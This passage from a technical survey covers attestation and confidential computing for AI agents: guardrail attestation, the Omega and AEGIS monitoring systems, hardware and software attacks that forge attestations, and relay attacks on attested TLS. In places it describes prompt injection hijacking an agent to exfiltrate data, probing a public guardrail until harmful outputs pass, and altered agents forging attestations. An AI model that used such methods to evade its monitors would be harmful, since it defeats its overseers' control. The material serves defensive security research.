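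The paper warns against presenting this as proof of safety. One of the guardrails used Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. It caught only 54% of the unsafe messages in the test data, and 41% of the messages it flagged were safe. Because the guardrail is public, a dishonest developer can also test responses against it until harmful ones get through. If the wrapper has a security flaw, the agent might run commands inside the enclave and bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers load only prompts, not executable code.

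The experiment also had the remote-model problem, because the wrapper called Llama Guard through an outside service instead of running it in the enclave. The attestation therefore shows that the wrapper's code was set to request a verdict from this service, but not which model produced the verdict.

### Attesting all the parts of an agent

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system meant to measure everything that influences an agent. Omega runs many agents in one confidential virtual machine, with the language model on an NVIDIA H100 in confidential mode. It combines the hashes of an agent's program, model, prompts and adapters (small sets of extra weights that adjust a model) into a single attested identity. It treats outside tools and other agents as untrusted until it has measured and authenticated them.

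Omega uses AMD's privilege levels to separate software inside the virtual machine. A small monitor runs at the highest level, a management layer runs below it, and the agents and the model run at the lowest level. The management layer starts the agents and checks their operations against a written policy. It also intercepts each tool call and each message to another agent, then records the action in a log that reveals tampering. An auditor can link a result to the agent's identity, its input and the policy in force.

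Much of Omega's design is meant to reduce overhead. A separate confidential virtual machine for every agent took about 18 seconds to boot, and AMD's hardware supports only around 500 on one server. Bodea and colleagues simulated 10,000 agents handling a million prompts over 12 hours. With one machine per agent, the median scheduling delay was 1.8 seconds, twice as long as with containers, a lighter form of isolation. One delay in a hundred exceeded 38 seconds, a threshold 22.5 times as high as with containers. Omega reuses the platform's measurements and adds only the parts that have changed, so it doesn't have to repeat the full attestation.

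In tests on MCPSecBench, a set of attacks on the connections between agents and tools, Omega's policies blocked a range of them while the agents continued to work. Omega matched the performance of deployments without confidential computing. Communication between agents was more than ten times faster than with separate confidential virtual machines.

Once Omega has validated a component, it assumes that the component behaves according to its measurement. Later compromise of the component, physical attacks, side channels and denial of service are outside its scope. Omega closes the gap in the worked example only if the model can run inside the system. An agent that uses a model on a provider's ordinary servers still depends on unattested weights. A measured model can also make bad decisions, and then the only protection is the policy, which somebody has to write so that it forbids the right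 actions.

### Attesting actions

Li and colleagues attest what an agent does rather than the program's identity. Their system, AEGIS, is for research supercomputers, where an agent runs with all the permissions of the scientist who started it. An attacker who plants instructions in a shared file can take over the agent without stealing a password. The site already permits the agent's encrypted connection to a language model, so the agent can then send data out through it.

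In AEGIS, each agent has a profile that lists the files, network addresses and tools it may use and how much data it may send. A monitor in the operating system's kernel tracks the agent's system calls, the requests a program makes to open a file or connect to a network. The monitor sends a signed record every second to a central verifier, which compares it with the profile. The verifier also checks for cooperation between agents, such as one agent writing to a file that another soon reads. Depending on the violation, AEGIS slows the agent down, removes its access to shared files, suspends it, or terminates it and revokes its credentials.

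Unlike a key server, AEGIS can stop an agent that has made no request. But its monitor signs its own records, so the evidence does not come from a TEE, and the design assumes that attackers start without administrator access to the cluster.

AEGIS detected four kinds of attack in all three trials of each, after a median of about half a second. This delay reflects the reporting interval, since the researchers started each attack midway through a one-second period. With reports every 10 seconds, detection took 5 seconds. Before detection, the agents sent out a median of 50 to 519 bytes, depending on the attack. The verifier used less than 0.055% of the processor's time, but constant monitoring made opening files 24% slower and reading them 28% slower in a worst-case test.

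Three simpler defences each caught two of the same four attacks, and a fourth defence caught none. AEGIS missed one attack whenever the researchers switched off any one of four specialised checks, and it missed all four when it had only basic rules about file locations. It raised no false alarms in six harmless workflows with 42 actions, but that sample is too small to estimate its false alarm rate in daily use.

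Li and colleagues say that the guarantee is only as strong as the profile. If the profile permits a harmful action, AEGIS reports an agent that takes it as compliant. AEGIS also detects a violation only after it has begun, and a leak of a few hundred bytes is enough to expose a password or an encryption key. The design suits sites that control both how jobs start and how they stop. A cloud host can't monitor a tenant's confidential virtual machine in this way unless the tenant runs the monitor inside it.

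## Attacks that expose secrets or forge attestations

Attestation has these gaps even when the hardware works as designed, and researchers have also broken the hardware. Some of their attacks read a TEE's memory, and others produce a false attestation document that passes every check. The physical attacks require someone to put a small device inside the server. The rest need only software, usually software that the host controls, such as the hypervisor.

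### Why a stolen attestation key is worse than a leaked secret

Suppose the company's approved agent runs in a confidential virtual machine, and an attacker reads the agent's data key from memory. The attacker can open the customer database, which is a serious loss, but the company can make the stolen key useless by re-encrypting the database with a new one.

An attacker who steals the key that a processor uses to sign attestation documents can forge a document containing the approved agent's measurement, the verifier's nonce and the attacker's own public key. The signature is valid under the manufacturer's certificate chain, the measurement matches the reference value and the nonce is fresh, so the company's key server encrypts the data key to the attacker's public key. The program that receives the data key could be an altered agent running on an ordinary laptop without a TEE.

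The theft also affects machines other than the one the key came from, because a verifier that accepts any genuine Intel processor will accept documents signed with a key from any of them. The attacker can therefore steal a key from whichever machine is easiest to reach, without attacking the company's server. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on the Ethereum research forum, describes how researchers used a forged attestation to join the test version of Secret Network, a blockchain that runs programs on private data. They received the network's "consensus seed", a secret meant only for attested machines.

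An attacker can also forge an attestation document without stealing a key by changing the stored measurement before the genuine hardware signs it. This works only on a machine the attacker has tampered with, whereas a stolen key can be used anywhere. In other attacks, the document is accurate when the hardware signs it, but the host breaks into the virtual machine afterwards.

### Devices on the memory bus

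The memory bus is the set of wires between the processor and the memory modules. An interposer is a small circuit board that fits between a module and its slot and can record or change the data passing through. The processor encrypts a TEE's data before sending it over these wires, but the encryption has two known weaknesses.

Intel's early SGX, on PCs, protected memory against tampering and replay as well as reading. According to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), the server version dropped the protections against tampering and replay so that it could encrypt up to 1 TB of memory instead of 512 MB. Server encryption is also deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An observer can't decrypt the ciphertext but can recognise when a value recurs. The encryption lacks freshness too, meaning that the processor can't tell whether the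 ciphertext it reads is the latest version or an old one.

WireTap and TEE.fail, both from 2025, exploited deterministic encryption using interposers that read memory traffic without altering it. The researchers could work out a machine's private key by matching repeated ciphertexts while it signed something. WireTap worked on SGX servers with DDR4, an older generation of memory. The equipment cost about $1,000, according to Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, and the attack took under 45 minutes, according to the forum post.

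TEE.fail extended the method to DDR5, the newer generation of memory, and to Intel TDX, for less than $1,000. Chuang and colleagues extracted the Intel-certified key that a machine uses to sign its attestation key. They could then create their own attestation keys and sign any SGX or TDX report. The machine they attacked had the status "UpToDate", Intel's highest rating, so its firmware had all the current fixes. One forged TDX document with nonsensical measurements still passed verification at that level.

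The result on AMD was narrower. Chuang and colleagues extracted an application's signing keys from a cryptographic library running in an SEV-SNP virtual machine, but they did not report stealing the AMD chip's own attestation key. Ciphertext hiding, a feature of AMD's recent processors, stops the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory but does not stop an interposer.

TEE.fail also bypassed NVIDIA's confidential computing mode without breaking the GPU. The attack combined a forged TDX attestation with a genuine GPU report from a different computer, so AI workloads passed the attestation checks while running with no TEE protection.

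Battering RAM and DDRop use active interposers, which change what the processor reads or writes. Battering RAM (2025) makes two memory addresses point to the same location, so an attacker can replay or replace encrypted data. Keysight puts the cost at under $50. The attack let researchers read and write SGX memory in plaintext and forge attestation on SEV-SNP, but only with DDR4.

DDR5's redesigned commands block that trick. In September, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) disclosed an attack that instead makes the memory discard a write without the processor noticing. The old data stays in place, decrypts correctly and looks current. The parts for the attack cost $159 per device in a batch of ten, excluding labour and research. *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing*, a September 2026 article in The Hacker News, calls DDRop the first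 attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system.

The researchers demonstrated two attacks on TDX that matter for attestation:

- They switched another tenant's virtual machine into debug mode and copied its memory in plain text. Each attempt had a 50% chance of success. Afterwards they restored the original setting, so the victim's attestation status was unchanged. TDX's optional "cryptographic integrity" mode prevents this.
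- They started a virtual machine of their own and replaced its launch measurement with that of a legitimate program. The TDX module then signed a valid report containing the false measurement. The optional mode does not prevent this, because the attacker is altering their own machine.

DDRop can also make SGX enclaves and SEV-SNP machines read old data, but the forged launch measurement is a result on TDX.

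### Attacks by the host's software

A host that controls the hypervisor can sometimes obtain secrets without opening the server. One side-channel attack, CounterSEVeillance, uses the processor's performance counters, which count events such as completed instructions (SecurityWeek, October 2024). These counts depend partly on the data a program is handling, so an attacker who reads them while a virtual machine protected by SEV-SNP is running can recover cryptographic keys. AMD's recent processors can shield the counters from the hypervisor, according to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026).

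The same SecurityWeek headline covered TDXdown, a side-channel attack on Intel TDX. In its report on TDX 1.5, Google says such research bypasses Intel's defences against single-stepping, in which the host interrupts a virtual machine after every instruction to observe it closely.

Skyfall, made public in November 2026, leaks data directly. If an SEV-SNP machine fails to start, part of its saved state remains in the processor's cache. *SKYFALL* explains that AMD processors use short address hashes to help find cached data, and two different addresses can have the same hash. The hypervisor can exploit a collision to read data it has no right to see. The team, from ETH Zurich and Google, recovered a disk-encryption key from a test machine. According to *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets*, a November 2026 article in The Hacker News, the researchers had modified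 that machine's kernel to pause while the key was in the registers. The researchers say a real attacker could single-step the machine to the same point instead.

These side channels expose secrets but leave the attestation report accurate. Mior, an attack that became public in the same week, both exposes secrets and forges attestations. AMD's security processor fills in SEV-SNP's table of memory-page owners at startup. *Mior* (2026) describes how a malicious host can leave part of that table unprotected while the processor's own checks still pass. The hypervisor can then rewrite the protections.

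The ETH Zurich team read and changed a protected machine's memory in all 1,000 test attempts. It also copied a harmless machine's measurement into a malicious one, so the malicious machine's genuine AMD reports described the harmless software. Mior requires control of the hypervisor and the BIOS (the motherboard's firmware), plus a device such as a graphics card. Many AI servers already have suitable cards. The team tested only one processor from Zen 5, the latest AMD server generation in the study, but thinks the two previous generations may also be vulnerable.

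Shen and Qin extracted an even more valuable secret, the root seed from which a chip derives all the keys that sign its attestation reports. Their attack targets Milan, the first generation of AMD processors with SEV-SNP. It requires control of the host and the ability to rewrite its firmware storage, which an administrator can often do remotely. The first part, MilanLaunchy, uses a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021 in the chip's read-only boot code to run custom firmware on the security processor. The second part, BadFuse, then exploits missing write protection on the fuses that store the seed.

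### The public reviews of Intel TDX

In February 2026, Google and Intel published a joint security review of version 1.5 of the TDX module. Intel's *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* says the two companies worked on the review for five months in 2025. They found five vulnerabilities, along with 35 lesser weaknesses, bugs and possible improvements.

The worst vulnerability concerned live migration, which moves a running virtual machine to another server. A malicious host could change a machine's status from "migratable" to "debug" and read its entire decrypted state. *Intel: Google Helped Us Find Vulnerabilities*, an article in the trade magazine CRN, quotes the researchers as saying that a host could do this after the machine had completed attestation. The company's key server could check a true report and release the data key to the approved agent, and the host could then take the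 key. The other four vulnerabilities could leak the TDX module's own memory to a malicious host or virtual machine. Intel patched all five.

There were public audits of TDX before this one, although Mishra (2026) calls it the first in a set of conference slides, *Running AI Agents Inside TEEs Without Losing Your Mind*. Google had examined TDX in 2023. Hania, Villard and colleagues (*Technical Report of Joint Security Review by Microsoft and Intel*, 2024) considered 29 routes of attack on version 1.5 over four months, found six vulnerabilities and made 15 further recommendations.

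One of the six allowed a host to forge attestations. During a migration, a small helper virtual machine protects the data in transit, including the measurements of the machine being moved. Verifiers identified the helper by a hash of its software, but that hash was part of the data the helper protected. A malicious helper could rewrite the measurements and remove the evidence of its identity. Intel fixed this by preventing migrations from carrying over the hash, so the report always identifies the helper on the destination server.

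The most damaging flaw in the 2026 review and the forgery flaw from 2024 both involved migration, which cloud hosts use to maintain servers without interrupting their customers. Adding migration to TDX gave the host more ways to interfere. In August 2026, Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* reported further TDX firmware flaws that the reviews had missed and that could let a host bypass attestation checks or decrypt protected memory. Google had already updated its servers.

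The main results compare as follows. An attacker also needs control of the host's software for TEE.fail and DDRop.

| Attack | Platform | Special access | Equipment cost | What the researchers obtained | Fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | SGX and SEV-SNP, DDR4 | Memory bus | Under $50 | SGX memory; false SEV-SNP attestation | No, Intel considers it out of scope |
| WireTap (2025) | SGX, DDR4 | Memory bus | About $1,000 | SGX attestation key | No, Intel considers it out of scope |
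| TEE.fail (2025) | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP, DDR5 | Memory bus | Under $1,000 | Any SGX or TDX report; application keys on SEV-SNP | No, Intel and AMD consider it out of scope |
| DDRop (2026) | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP, DDR5 | Memory bus | $159 | Memory and false measurements on TDX; replay of old data | An optional TDX mode stops the debug attack but not the forgery |
| CounterSEVeillance (2024) | SEV-SNP | Hypervisor | None | Cryptographic keys | Recent processors can shield the counters |
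| Migration flaw (2026 review) | TDX | Hypervisor | None | Entire state of a virtual machine | Yes |
| MilanLaunchy and BadFuse (2026) | SEV-SNP on Milan | Hypervisor and firmware storage | None | Seed for all the chip's signing keys | No, AMD saw no need to act on BadFuse |
| Mior (2026) | SEV-SNP | Hypervisor and BIOS | A graphics card or similar | Memory and false measurements | Firmware in August; BIOS update planned for December |
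| Skyfall (2026) | SEV-SNP | Hypervisor | None | Register contents and a disk key | Microcode in August; BIOS update planned for November |

### Rejecting old firmware and stolen keys

A firmware update helps a verifier only if the verifier can tell updated machines from vulnerable ones. Verifiers couldn't do this on older AMD processors because each chip had one permanent attestation key. An attacker could install old firmware, exploit a flaw in it to steal the key, and sign reports that falsely listed the newest firmware version.

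With SEV-SNP, AMD made the signing key depend on the firmware version. Each updatable layer of firmware has a security version from 0 to 255. The chip starts with its root seed and hashes it repeatedly, using fewer hashes for newer versions. In simplified form, for one layer:

seed for version v = root seed hashed (255 − v) times

Version 24 therefore gets the result of 231 hashes, and version 23 the result of 232. An attacker who breaks version 23 cannot feasibly obtain the seed for version 24, because that would require reversing a hash. Newer firmware can easily compute the keys of older versions by hashing its own seed further, which AMD intended so that a host can return to an earlier version.

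The verifier asks AMD for the certificate that matches the chip and the versions in the report. If the signature is valid under that certificate, the machine had access to the right key. But AMD's certificates for old versions are genuine too, so the verifier must also enforce minimum versions. For a flaw disclosed in February 2025, Google Cloud lists the minimums as 4 for the bootloader, 24 for the SEV-SNP firmware and 219 for the processor's microcode. A verifier should refuse a report with microcode version 218 even if the measurement of the company's agent is correct.

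BadFuse defeats this scheme on Milan, because anyone with the root seed can calculate the key for every version. Shen and Qin quote AMD's reply that no action was necessary, since the attack depends on MilanLaunchy, which uses a flaw that was already public. The reply does not address the main problem, which is that versioned keys were supposed to make a break of old firmware harmless to updated machines, and AMD cannot change the read-only boot code in chips it has sold. Shen and Qin recommend better write protection for the fuses, which would help future chips. For existing ones, a cautious verifier can reject Milan processors or accept only individual chips it has reason to trust.

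Checking Intel's firmware status would not have caught TEE.fail, because the stolen key came from an up-to-date machine. Flashbots, which develops trading infrastructure for the Ethereum blockchain and uses TDX, notes in *Mind the Gap* that Intel can revoke a compromised machine's certificate. Verifiers that download the current revocation list will then reject that machine's documents. But Intel can do this only after someone discovers the theft, and a well-made forgery looks the same as a genuine document.

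After a fix or a theft, the company in the example would have to do several things:

1. Raise the minimum firmware version and download the latest revocation lists.
2. Make every running agent attest again, since an attestation from last month may describe firmware that is now known to be vulnerable.
3. Release keys only to the machines that pass.
4. Replace any secret that a vulnerable machine may have exposed, because new firmware does not make a copied key useless.

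Mishra advises developers to build re-attestation and renewed key release into a system from the start. Developers also need a plan for the delay before hosts can update. AMD lists firmware for Mior dated 12 August, but planned to give server makers the accompanying platform firmware only in December. If a verifier requires a fix before hosts can install it, honest hosts will be shut out, but vulnerable machines will be accepted until the fix is required.

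Google Cloud tells customers that they don't need to do anything about most of these flaws because it has already updated its servers. A customer who relies on that statement is trusting the host. The customer can check the update using the version numbers in an AMD attestation report, as long as the chip's keys are safe.

### The vendors' threat model

Intel and AMD reply that physical attacks are outside their threat model, the set of attackers a product is designed to stop. Intel (2025) says its memory encryption gives limited confidentiality against physical attackers and no protection against tampering or replay, and that it published these limits in 2021. It therefore did not plan to issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a vulnerability, for WireTap or Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position on the DDR5 attack, which affects its fourth- and fifth-generation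 Xeon processors and Xeon 6. AMD plans no fix for the TEE.fail attack. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the encryption in existing processors with a microcode update.

For a customer of a large cloud company, the vendors' position is reasonable. The forum post describes Google data centres with armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control. Attaching an interposer there would involve several people and might leave traces. A host caught stealing from one customer would also risk losing the others. The post quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on firmware transparency at Google, as saying that confidential computing is for making forced disclosure of customer data "technically too expensive", which does not require a TEE to be unbreakable.

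But vendors and cloud companies also present TEEs as protection from the cloud provider, which has physical access to the machines. De Meulemeester and colleagues point out that DDRop needs one short visit, after which the attacker can carry out the rest of the attack through software. They suggest that a technician could make the visit, someone could tamper with the memory modules before delivery, or a government could compel access.

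Cost is no longer much of a barrier to these attacks. Earlier work put the price of equipment for intercepting memory traffic at around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts for under $1,000. The parts for DDRop cost under $200.

Some systems also can't rely on data-centre security. Certain blockchain networks let anyone join with their own server if it produces a valid attestation, so the person the TEE is supposed to restrain may keep the machine at home. Flashbots argues that physical access barely matters to a company that has a contract with its cloud provider, but matters a great deal to participants who don't know or trust one another. Intel advises relying parties to understand how well the machines they trust are physically protected. A standard attestation document doesn't include this information, and proving a machine's location requires additional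 evidence.

The vendors' reply does not apply to attacks that use only software. The Mior team says it stayed within AMD's own threat model, which treats the hypervisor and the BIOS as potentially malicious. AMD issued fixes for Mior and Skyfall but refused to act on BadFuse. That refusal is harder to defend, because Shen and Qin made the same assumptions about the attacker and never touched the hardware.

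With current firmware, the threat model therefore suits a tenant who trusts the host's staff and buildings but worries that hackers might take over the host's hypervisor. It does not support a claim that nobody at the host can read the tenant's data or forge an attestation report.

### Who can use the attacks

Nearly all these attacks require access that the host already has. A dishonest host could read the data of a tenant who relied on the TEE for secrecy. It could also run the altered version of the company's agent and show the key server an attestation of the approved one. An employee of the host or an intruder who had taken over the hypervisor could attempt the software attacks, although some also require changes to the BIOS.

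A tenant's program, such as an AI agent in a rented virtual machine, usually can't attach a device to the memory bus, rewrite the BIOS or replace the hypervisor beneath it. It would need help from someone with physical access, or at least a machine on which it controlled the lower layers. A tenant who rents a whole physical server is closer to having that control, because the server doesn't have to run the hosting provider's hypervisor.

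The attacker is not always the host. The four lesser vulnerabilities in the 2026 TDX review could leak data to a malicious virtual machine as well as to the host. Hania and colleagues also described a version of their forgery that a customer could carry out, but only with a compromised computer inside the cloud's network. Intel has fixed these flaws.

The need for access limits who can steal an attestation key, but anyone who gets a copy can use it. An extracted key is a short string of data that the thief can copy or sell. An altered agent that obtained one could sign its own false attestations from any computer until a verifier learned of the theft and rejected the key.

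The published evidence comes from researchers, who mostly attacked their own machines or test networks. Google Cloud found no evidence that anyone had exploited the AMD flaws it reported in August 2024 and February 2025, but a host that secretly copied memory or signed a false report might leave nothing for a customer to find.

### What applies to AWS Nitro

Most of these results do not apply directly to Nitro enclaves, which do not use TDX, SGX or SEV-SNP for isolation or attestation.

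| Result | Effect on a Nitro enclave |
|---|---|
| Stolen Intel or AMD attestation key | None, because AWS signs Nitro documents with its own keys |
| False launch measurement on TDX or SEV-SNP | None, because the Nitro Hypervisor measures the image |
| Memory access through an interposer | The attacks on Intel and AMD encryption do not apply as such, but Nitro does not claim to stop a physical attacker inside AWS |
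| Memory access through a malicious hypervisor | The attacker needs no such flaw, because the hypervisor is what isolates the enclave |

Nitro avoids these failures largely because AWS promises less protection. According to the Mior paper, the attack gives a host no new power over ordinary virtual machines, which already trust the host and its firmware. The same is true of a Nitro enclave. The forum post concludes that Nitro does not help a customer who fears an AWS insider with physical access. AWS also rents out SEV-SNP machines, and attacks on AMD's design matter to tenants who chose those machines for protection from AWS.

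The equivalent disaster for Nitro would be the theft of an AWS signing key. The three-hour certificates would limit the harm from a stolen document-signing key. A stolen key higher in the chain could do damage for longer, because the thief could use it to certify new signing keys.

Verifiers have less control over Nitro's firmware than over AMD's, because an enclave's attestation document does not cover the hypervisor. If AWS fixed a flaw in the Nitro Hypervisor, a key server could not use the document to refuse enclaves on servers still running the old version.

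## Genuine attestations from the wrong machine

An attestation document can mislead a verifier even when nobody has stolen an attestation key or altered a measurement. The document may describe one machine while the verifier is connected to another. It may also come from a real TEE in a place where someone can tamper with the hardware.

### Replay and relay

Suppose a customer wants to send bank details to the company's approved agent, and an attacker is running an altered copy on another computer. In a replay attack, the attacker records one of the approved agent's attestation documents and later presents it as the altered copy's own. The customer's nonce prevents this because the old document doesn't contain it.

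A nonce does not prevent a relay attack:

1. The attacker redirects the customer's connection to the altered agent, which receives the nonce.
2. The altered agent connects to the approved agent and sends it the same nonce.
3. The approved agent's TEE signs a new attestation document that contains the nonce.
4. The altered agent forwards this document to the customer.

The signature, measurements and nonce are all correct. They show that the approved agent's hardware signed the document recently, but not that the approved agent is at the other end of the customer's connection.

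Relaying doesn't expose the secrets that KMS releases, because KMS encrypts them for the enclave. A customer who exchanges many messages with an agent needs similar protection for the whole connection.

### Attested TLS

Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the standard protocol for encrypting internet connections. It begins with a handshake, in which the client and server calculate a shared secret and derive encryption keys from it. The server normally proves its identity with a certificate. Attested TLS adds an attestation document so the client can also check what software the server is running.

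IETF's *Pre-, Intra- and Post-handshake Attestation* (2026) divides the designs by timing:

- In pre-handshake attestation, the server prepares the document before the client connects, so the document can't contain the client's nonce. Sardar (2025) found that one such protocol, Interoperable RA-TLS, did not guarantee a fresh document.
- In intra-handshake or "early" attestation, the server sends the document during the handshake.
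- In post-handshake attestation, the client requests the document once the encrypted connection exists.

Muhammad Usama Sardar, a researcher at TU Dresden, led two studies of these designs. The first, *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, found diversion attacks on Intel's RA-TLS and on a draft IETF standard for intra-handshake attestation. In a diversion attack, the attacker redirects a connection from the intended server to a machine they have compromised. The client may still receive a valid attestation with the expected measurements, because these protocols check which software the server runs but don't reliably establish which server it is.

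The second study, with Viacheslav Dubeyko and Jean-Marie Jacquet, found relay attacks on intra-handshake attestation. The researchers started with a version of the protocol that already blocked diversion, to show that relaying would still be possible. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), a brief on a report in The Register, conflates the two studies by describing diversion and then giving the results on relaying.

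### Seven ways to tie an attestation to a connection

The relay study used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. *Early Attestation Considered Very Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) gives the results for seven "binding mechanisms", which link the document to the connection. The weakest of three levels of success links the document to the shared secret, the next to the key that encrypts the handshake, and the strongest to the key that encrypts the client's application data.

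| What the document is tied to | Where it appears | Strongest link achieved |
|---|---|---|
| The client's TLS nonce | None listed | None |
| A separate attestation nonce | None listed | None |
| An "early exporter", a value derived early in the handshake | None listed | Shared secret |
| The server's public key | None listed | None |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | None listed | Shared secret |
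| Attestation nonce and public key | Contrast, Cocos AI, Meta's Private Processing, a demonstration by an industry group | None |
| Attestation nonce, early exporter and public key | An early version of the IETF draft | Shared secret |

All seven allowed relay attacks. The researchers' improved method tied the attestation to the handshake key but not to the application key, because the application key depends on the server's last handshake message, and the server has to send its attestation before that message.

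The most widely used method puts the server's public key in the document. This would defeat the simple relay above, because the altered agent would need the matching private key to complete the handshake. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33697* says that an attacker must first extract this key, for instance through physical access or a side channel. Sardar (2026) gives two easier possibilities: someone outside the TEE may have supplied the key when the agent started, or a bug in the agent's code may leak it. An attacker with the key can forward the approved agent's genuine document, complete the handshake and read what the customer sends.

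Sardar and colleagues argue that the scheme should withstand this theft. The attestation key is still secure, so the customer could reasonably expect a fresh attestation to show that the connection ends at another machine.

### How vendors and the IETF responded

CVE-2026-33697 appeared on 26 March 2026, more than five months after the researchers first reported the flaw to a vendor. It has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. The entry covers versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 of Cocos AI, a platform on which several parties can compute on confidential data. Sardar and colleagues say the same flaw affects other products. Their draft gives this status at 26 November 2026:

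| Product or specification | Status |
|---|---|
| Cocos AI | Moved to post-handshake attestation in version 0.9.0 |
| Privasys's versions of two TLS libraries | Archived; the company moved to post-handshake attestation |
| Demonstration by the Confidential Computing Consortium | Archived in July |
| Original IETF draft | Withdrawn in July |
| Contrast, from Edgeless Systems | Vulnerable, with an optional workaround |
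| Meta's Private Processing | Vulnerable |

Trail of Bits had not found the relay attack in its review of Meta's service, according to Sardar.

The draft comes from people who found the flaws and does not represent an IETF consensus. Its count of 20 published CVEs includes faults in areas such as key storage and data parsing, so it is a poor measure of how easy relaying is. The draft also cites Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, as support. The BSI told The Register that confidential computing alone can't meet the requirements for digital sovereignty, which is a broader point and does not confirm the attack.

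Anjuna, a confidential-computing company, accepted the finding but disputed some of the coverage. Van Lare (2026) argues in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* that the flaw lies in one way of binding an attestation to a connection and leaves the hardware root of trust intact. Van Lare recommends attesting a machine before giving it secrets, as Anjuna's own product does.

The IETF has a working group on the problem, called SEAT. Its charter, *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*, calls for a standard that binds attestation to a TLS 1.3 connection and allows a fresh attestation for each connection. The group may add extensions to TLS but can't change its existing messages or how it derives keys. The charter also calls for formal analysis while the group writes the standard. In November 2025, an IETF area director told the group that "nothing is excluded at this point". A newer draft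 still includes intra-handshake attestation, although Sardar and colleagues say it remains open to relaying because the value that binds the attestation document to the connection isn't derived directly from a shared secret.

They favour post-handshake attestation alone. After the handshake, both sides have the final keys, and the TEE can sign a value derived from them. In the example, the customer's connection to the altered agent and the altered agent's connection to the approved one have different keys, so a relayed document would contain the wrong value. This approach requires one extra exchange of messages. Sardar helped to develop the proposal, and its formal analysis was still under way when the *Identity Crisis* talk described it.

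*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) presents TLSLatch, which ties an attestation to state from the current connection without requiring changes to the application, its certificates or its TLS library.

### What an attestation leaves out about location

Even if the connection ends at the attested machine, that machine may be in an unsafe place. An attestation from Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP looks the same whether the processor is in a guarded data centre or in a garage, where the owner could attach an interposer to the memory bus. *TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that diversion is dangerous only when it leads to a machine open to physical attack.

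The software's measurements don't reveal the location either. Google publishes the firmware for its confidential virtual machines, and *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* points out that anyone can run it on their own TDX server and produce an attestation that looks like one from Google Cloud. The TDX document identifies the processor, but Google's signature does not link that processor to one of its buildings. According to the post, Google was working on such a link.

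A Nitro attestation avoids this problem because only AWS can sign one. Microsoft Azure deals with it by giving its virtual TPMs certificates that show they belong to Azure.

Location matters most to people who don't operate the machine. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI company that runs its service in a reputable cloud. The company knows where its machines are, but its customers have to trust what it tells them.

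### Data Center Execution Assurance

Rezabek and colleagues propose Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), which combines the chip maker's root of trust with the data-centre operator's. The operator certifies a physical TPM in each server. On a server that one tenant rents as a whole, the process is as follows:

1. As the server starts, an Intel feature called Trusted Execution Technology measures the hypervisor and a virtual TPM. It records these measurements in PCRs 17 and 18 of the physical TPM.
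2. The virtual TPM creates a signing key that works only while those registers hold approved values. The physical TPM signs a hash of the matching public key.
3. The confidential virtual machine includes a hash of the same public key in its Intel attestation document.
4. The verifier sends a nonce and receives both the Intel document and a signed statement from the virtual TPM. It checks both certificate chains and nonces, the hash of the key, and whether the two sets of measurements agree.

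The main target is a "mix-and-match" attack. The attacker runs the virtual machine on a server in a garage but forwards its TPM requests to a genuine cloud server, hoping to combine the garage server's Intel document with the cloud server's proof of location. The public key in the Intel document would then not match the key that signed the cloud server's statement. The attacker also can't move the cloud server's signing key to the garage, because the key depends on that server's physical TPM.

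Matching measurements alone would not be enough, since two servers with identical software produce identical values. The operator's certificate identifies the particular server.

Rezabek and colleagues proved that DCEA gives the same security as an ideal TEE that could attest its own cloud location, even if an attacker controls the host's software. They also built a prototype on Google Cloud. The proof assumes that nobody tampers with the hardware, so it relies on the operator to guard the building. The researchers expect the operator to stay honest to protect its reputation, but the forum post points out that a government could secretly compel it to cooperate.

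DCEA is weaker on ordinary cloud virtual machines, where the verifier must trust the provider to run the virtual TPM and issue its certificates honestly. DCEA also requires providers to give tenants access to the TPM and support measured startup. Flashbots, where several of the researchers work, says some providers may be reluctant to expose these internal details. The TPM's certificates can also reveal the region where a tenant's machine runs. To keep this private, the virtual machine could do the comparison itself and report only whether it succeeded.

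### Lists of known machines

A simpler remedy is to keep a list of processors in known data centres. Intel's attestation certificates already contain an identifier for the machine, so a verifier can reject any machine that isn't on the list. The list also limits the use of stolen attestation keys. A thief who extracts a key from an unlisted server can't give it a listed server's identifier, because Intel signed the certificate that contains the identifier.

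The cloud provider can sign such a list. If it won't, witnesses can vouch for the machines instead. The forum post uses the name "Proof of Cloud" for a scheme that relies on such witnesses. Flashbots uses the same name for any cryptographic proof, including DCEA, that a workload is running on hardware in a known environment.

The main objection is that the verifier now has to trust whoever compiles the list. Sardar and colleagues raise this about the optional workaround in Contrast, whose users rely on hardware identifiers that Edgeless Systems provides. A mistaken or dishonest entry would pass the check. An entry can also become false if someone moves or sells the server.

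The charge is correct, but it also applies to the alternatives. A processor can't detect whether the building around it has guards, so some person or organisation has to vouch for that. Flashbots accepts this and argues that tenants already trust a data-centre operator without being able to check which one it is. A signed list at least identifies the party responsible. An operator's list of its own servers is better evidence than a software vendor's list, because the operator controls the machines and should know when one is removed.

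### Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement

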